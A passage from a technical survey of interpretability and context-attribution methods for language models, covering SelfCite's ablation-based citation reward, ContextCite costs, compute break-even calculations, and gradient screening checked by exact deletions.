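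CircuitLasso only needs to read activations, but its regression weights can reflect correlation rather than influence. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues attribute this to words that often occur together in the data. They warn against treating the weights as exact causal effects, so the connections are candidates to test with patching.

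A method based on attention can also reuse its training. After *OmniTrace* has fitted its weights for the attention heads, it needs only the attention from an ordinary run of the model.

### Training a model to cite what matters

SelfCite moves the cost of ablation into training the model that writes the citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a proposed citation by comparing two altered prompts. With E for the cited sentences and r for the statement they follow,

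reward = log p(r | E, Q) − log p(r | C without E, Q)

The reward is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the context does not. This handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out does. Suppose again that a statement has a probability of 0.95 if the prompt contains either of two passages, and 0.10 if it contains neither. Citing one passage gives a reward of 0, because the remaining passage makes the statement just as likely. Citing both gives log(0.95/0.10), or 2.25.

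If the model would write the statement from memory with a probability of 0.95, every citation has a reward of about 0. The procedure still chooses the candidate with the highest reward, so it can select a post-rationalised citation. Requiring a minimum reward would let the system leave such statements uncited.

The simplest way to use the reward is to sample ten citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. After removing duplicates, Chuang and colleagues had 4.8 candidates per statement on average. Each candidate needs one scoring pass over nearly the whole context and a short one over the cited sentences. A response with five statements therefore needs about 24 long passes, while ContextCite with 32 removals needs the equivalent of 16 full-length passes.

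To avoid this computation on every response, the researchers trained the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, using 2,000 documents with questions. At five statements per response, scoring the candidates takes about 48,000 long passes, in addition to the training. The selected citations tended to be longer, so the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter originals. Citation F1 on HotpotQA then rose from 64.1 to 71.5. Without the added sentences, the model learned to cite more text, and F1 fell to 60.5.

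The next table gives average F1 on five datasets and the extra computation per response after training, again assuming five statements. LongCite-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had already trained to cite.

| Method | Citation F1 | Extra full-length passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to cite | 19.7 | 0 |
| ContextCite, 32 removals | 64.3 | 16 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 68.9 | 128 |
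| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 0 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten | 77.5 | 24 |
| LongCite-8B after SelfCite training | 77.9 | 0 |
| SelfCite training and best of ten | 79.1 | 24 |

Training kept the whole benefit of selecting the best citation without the extra computation for each response. Answer correctness barely changed. When the number of training examples increased from 2,000 to 8,000, F1 on HotpotQA fell back to 64.4.

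The reward measures influence, but GPT-4o judged these citations only by whether they support the statements, so the improvement could come from choosing better supporting evidence. To test for influence, one could delete the cited sentences and compare how far the statement's probability falls in the model before and after training. Even if the model improves on average, measuring influence for a particular response still requires running the deletion.

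### When training pays off

The number of responses needed to recover a training cost is

responses = training cost / (old cost per response − new cost per response)

If training takes one million passes and reduces attribution from 32 passes per response to one, the savings exceed the training compute after about 32,300 responses. An operator who attributes 1,000 answers a day would reach that number in about a month. At ten disputed answers a day, it would take almost nine years, and the operator would probably have replaced the model long before then.

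If the operator checks each learned attribution with five exact deletions, the saving falls to 26 passes per response and the break-even point rises to about 38,500 responses. Retraining for a new model restarts the count. The calculation assumes that every pass takes the same compute, so the training total should count a backward pass as two forward passes and include the runs that produced the training data.

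### Screening first, then checking exactly

A cheap method can be useful without being accurate if exact tests follow it. For one statement and a prompt of 98 sentences, an experimenter with an open model could proceed as follows:

1. Score the statement with all the documents and compute the gradient. Score it again with no documents.
2. Shortlist the ten sentences with the largest gradient scores.
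3. Delete each of these sentences separately and score the statement again.
4. Delete all ten together. Then restore them and delete everything else.

This design takes the equivalent of about 14 full-length forward passes, compared with 99 for leave-one-out. ContextCite with 32 removals takes about 16, so the design saves little compared with ContextCite, but it measures the leading candidates exactly. Without access to gradients, the experimenter could use a small substitute model to make the shortlist, as AttriBoT does.

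Step 4 tests the shortlist as a whole. Suppose that deleting all the documents lowers the statement's log-probability by 4.6:

| Fall after deleting the shortlist | Fall after keeping only the shortlist | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.1 | The shortlist contains the evidence the model needs |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The same evidence also occurs outside the shortlist |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | Screening missed the cause |
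| 4.5 | 4.5 | The model needs sentences from both groups |

In the last three cases, the experimenter can extend the shortlist and repeat the tests. Deleting sentences as a group is much more likely to reveal a missed cause than deleting a few at random, because if one of the 88 sentences outside the shortlist matters, five random deletions have a 94 per cent chance of missing it.

If deleting all the documents barely changes the probability, the model can produce the statement without them, and extending the shortlist will not show whether it used them in the original run. The documents may also have influenced the statement through an earlier sentence of the answer, which the scoring holds fixed. Some screening methods can also miss a cause. For example, a search for supporting text will discard a passage that the model misread.

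Screening for components can fail in similar ways. Khadka used gradients to select 3,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections before the search began. For induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the selection had to include about 16,000 connections before it contained a faithful circuit, so Khadka dropped that behaviour from the study. On the other behaviours, a gradient-based circuit of the same size as the final circuit would have omitted 30 to 50 per cent of its connections because they ranked too low. Deleting the omitted connections from the final circuits reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours tested.

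The errors may also fall mainly on one type of component. Arora and colleagues found that rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from their own mostly on MLPs, not attention heads. A gradient-based shortlist for the citation bracket could therefore include the right heads but omit an important MLP. Patching a few MLPs from every part of the ranking would help detect this.

### Requirements for a better method

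Anyone who claims that a method needs less computation than another should report its total on the same responses as the other method, counted in forward passes over the full prompt. By that measure, a new way to find influential passages should need fewer than the 16 passes that ContextCite uses with 32 removals, while predicting the effects of new deletions at least as well. The total should include any training computation, divided by a stated number of responses. Researchers should report waiting time separately, because only some methods can run all their passes at once.

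The access requirement should be the least that the method needs from a host. For a closed model, a useful target is a method that needs only response scoring. A method that needs derivatives could still work if the host ran it and returned one score per passage, but users would need a way to check those scores, such as deleting a few passages themselves.

Each score should also come with an error estimate that users can test. If a method gives 95 per cent intervals, the effects of about 190 of 200 exact deletions should fall inside them, including deletions of passages with low scores. Liaw and colleagues' algorithm estimates its sampling error, and in the cases they showed, this estimate stayed above the variation they observed. The estimate does not include error from cutting off the Taylor series or discarding extreme samples. Tests should also include prompts with repeated facts and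 deletions of whole groups.

Transfer between models needs a separate test. Khadka worked only with GPT-2 small, and Arora and colleagues transferred scores between tasks in the same model. An experimenter could develop a procedure for scoring heads on Llama-3.1-8B, apply it unchanged to a Qwen model, and count the new passes and labelled examples it needs to reach the same accuracy, measured against exact interventions.
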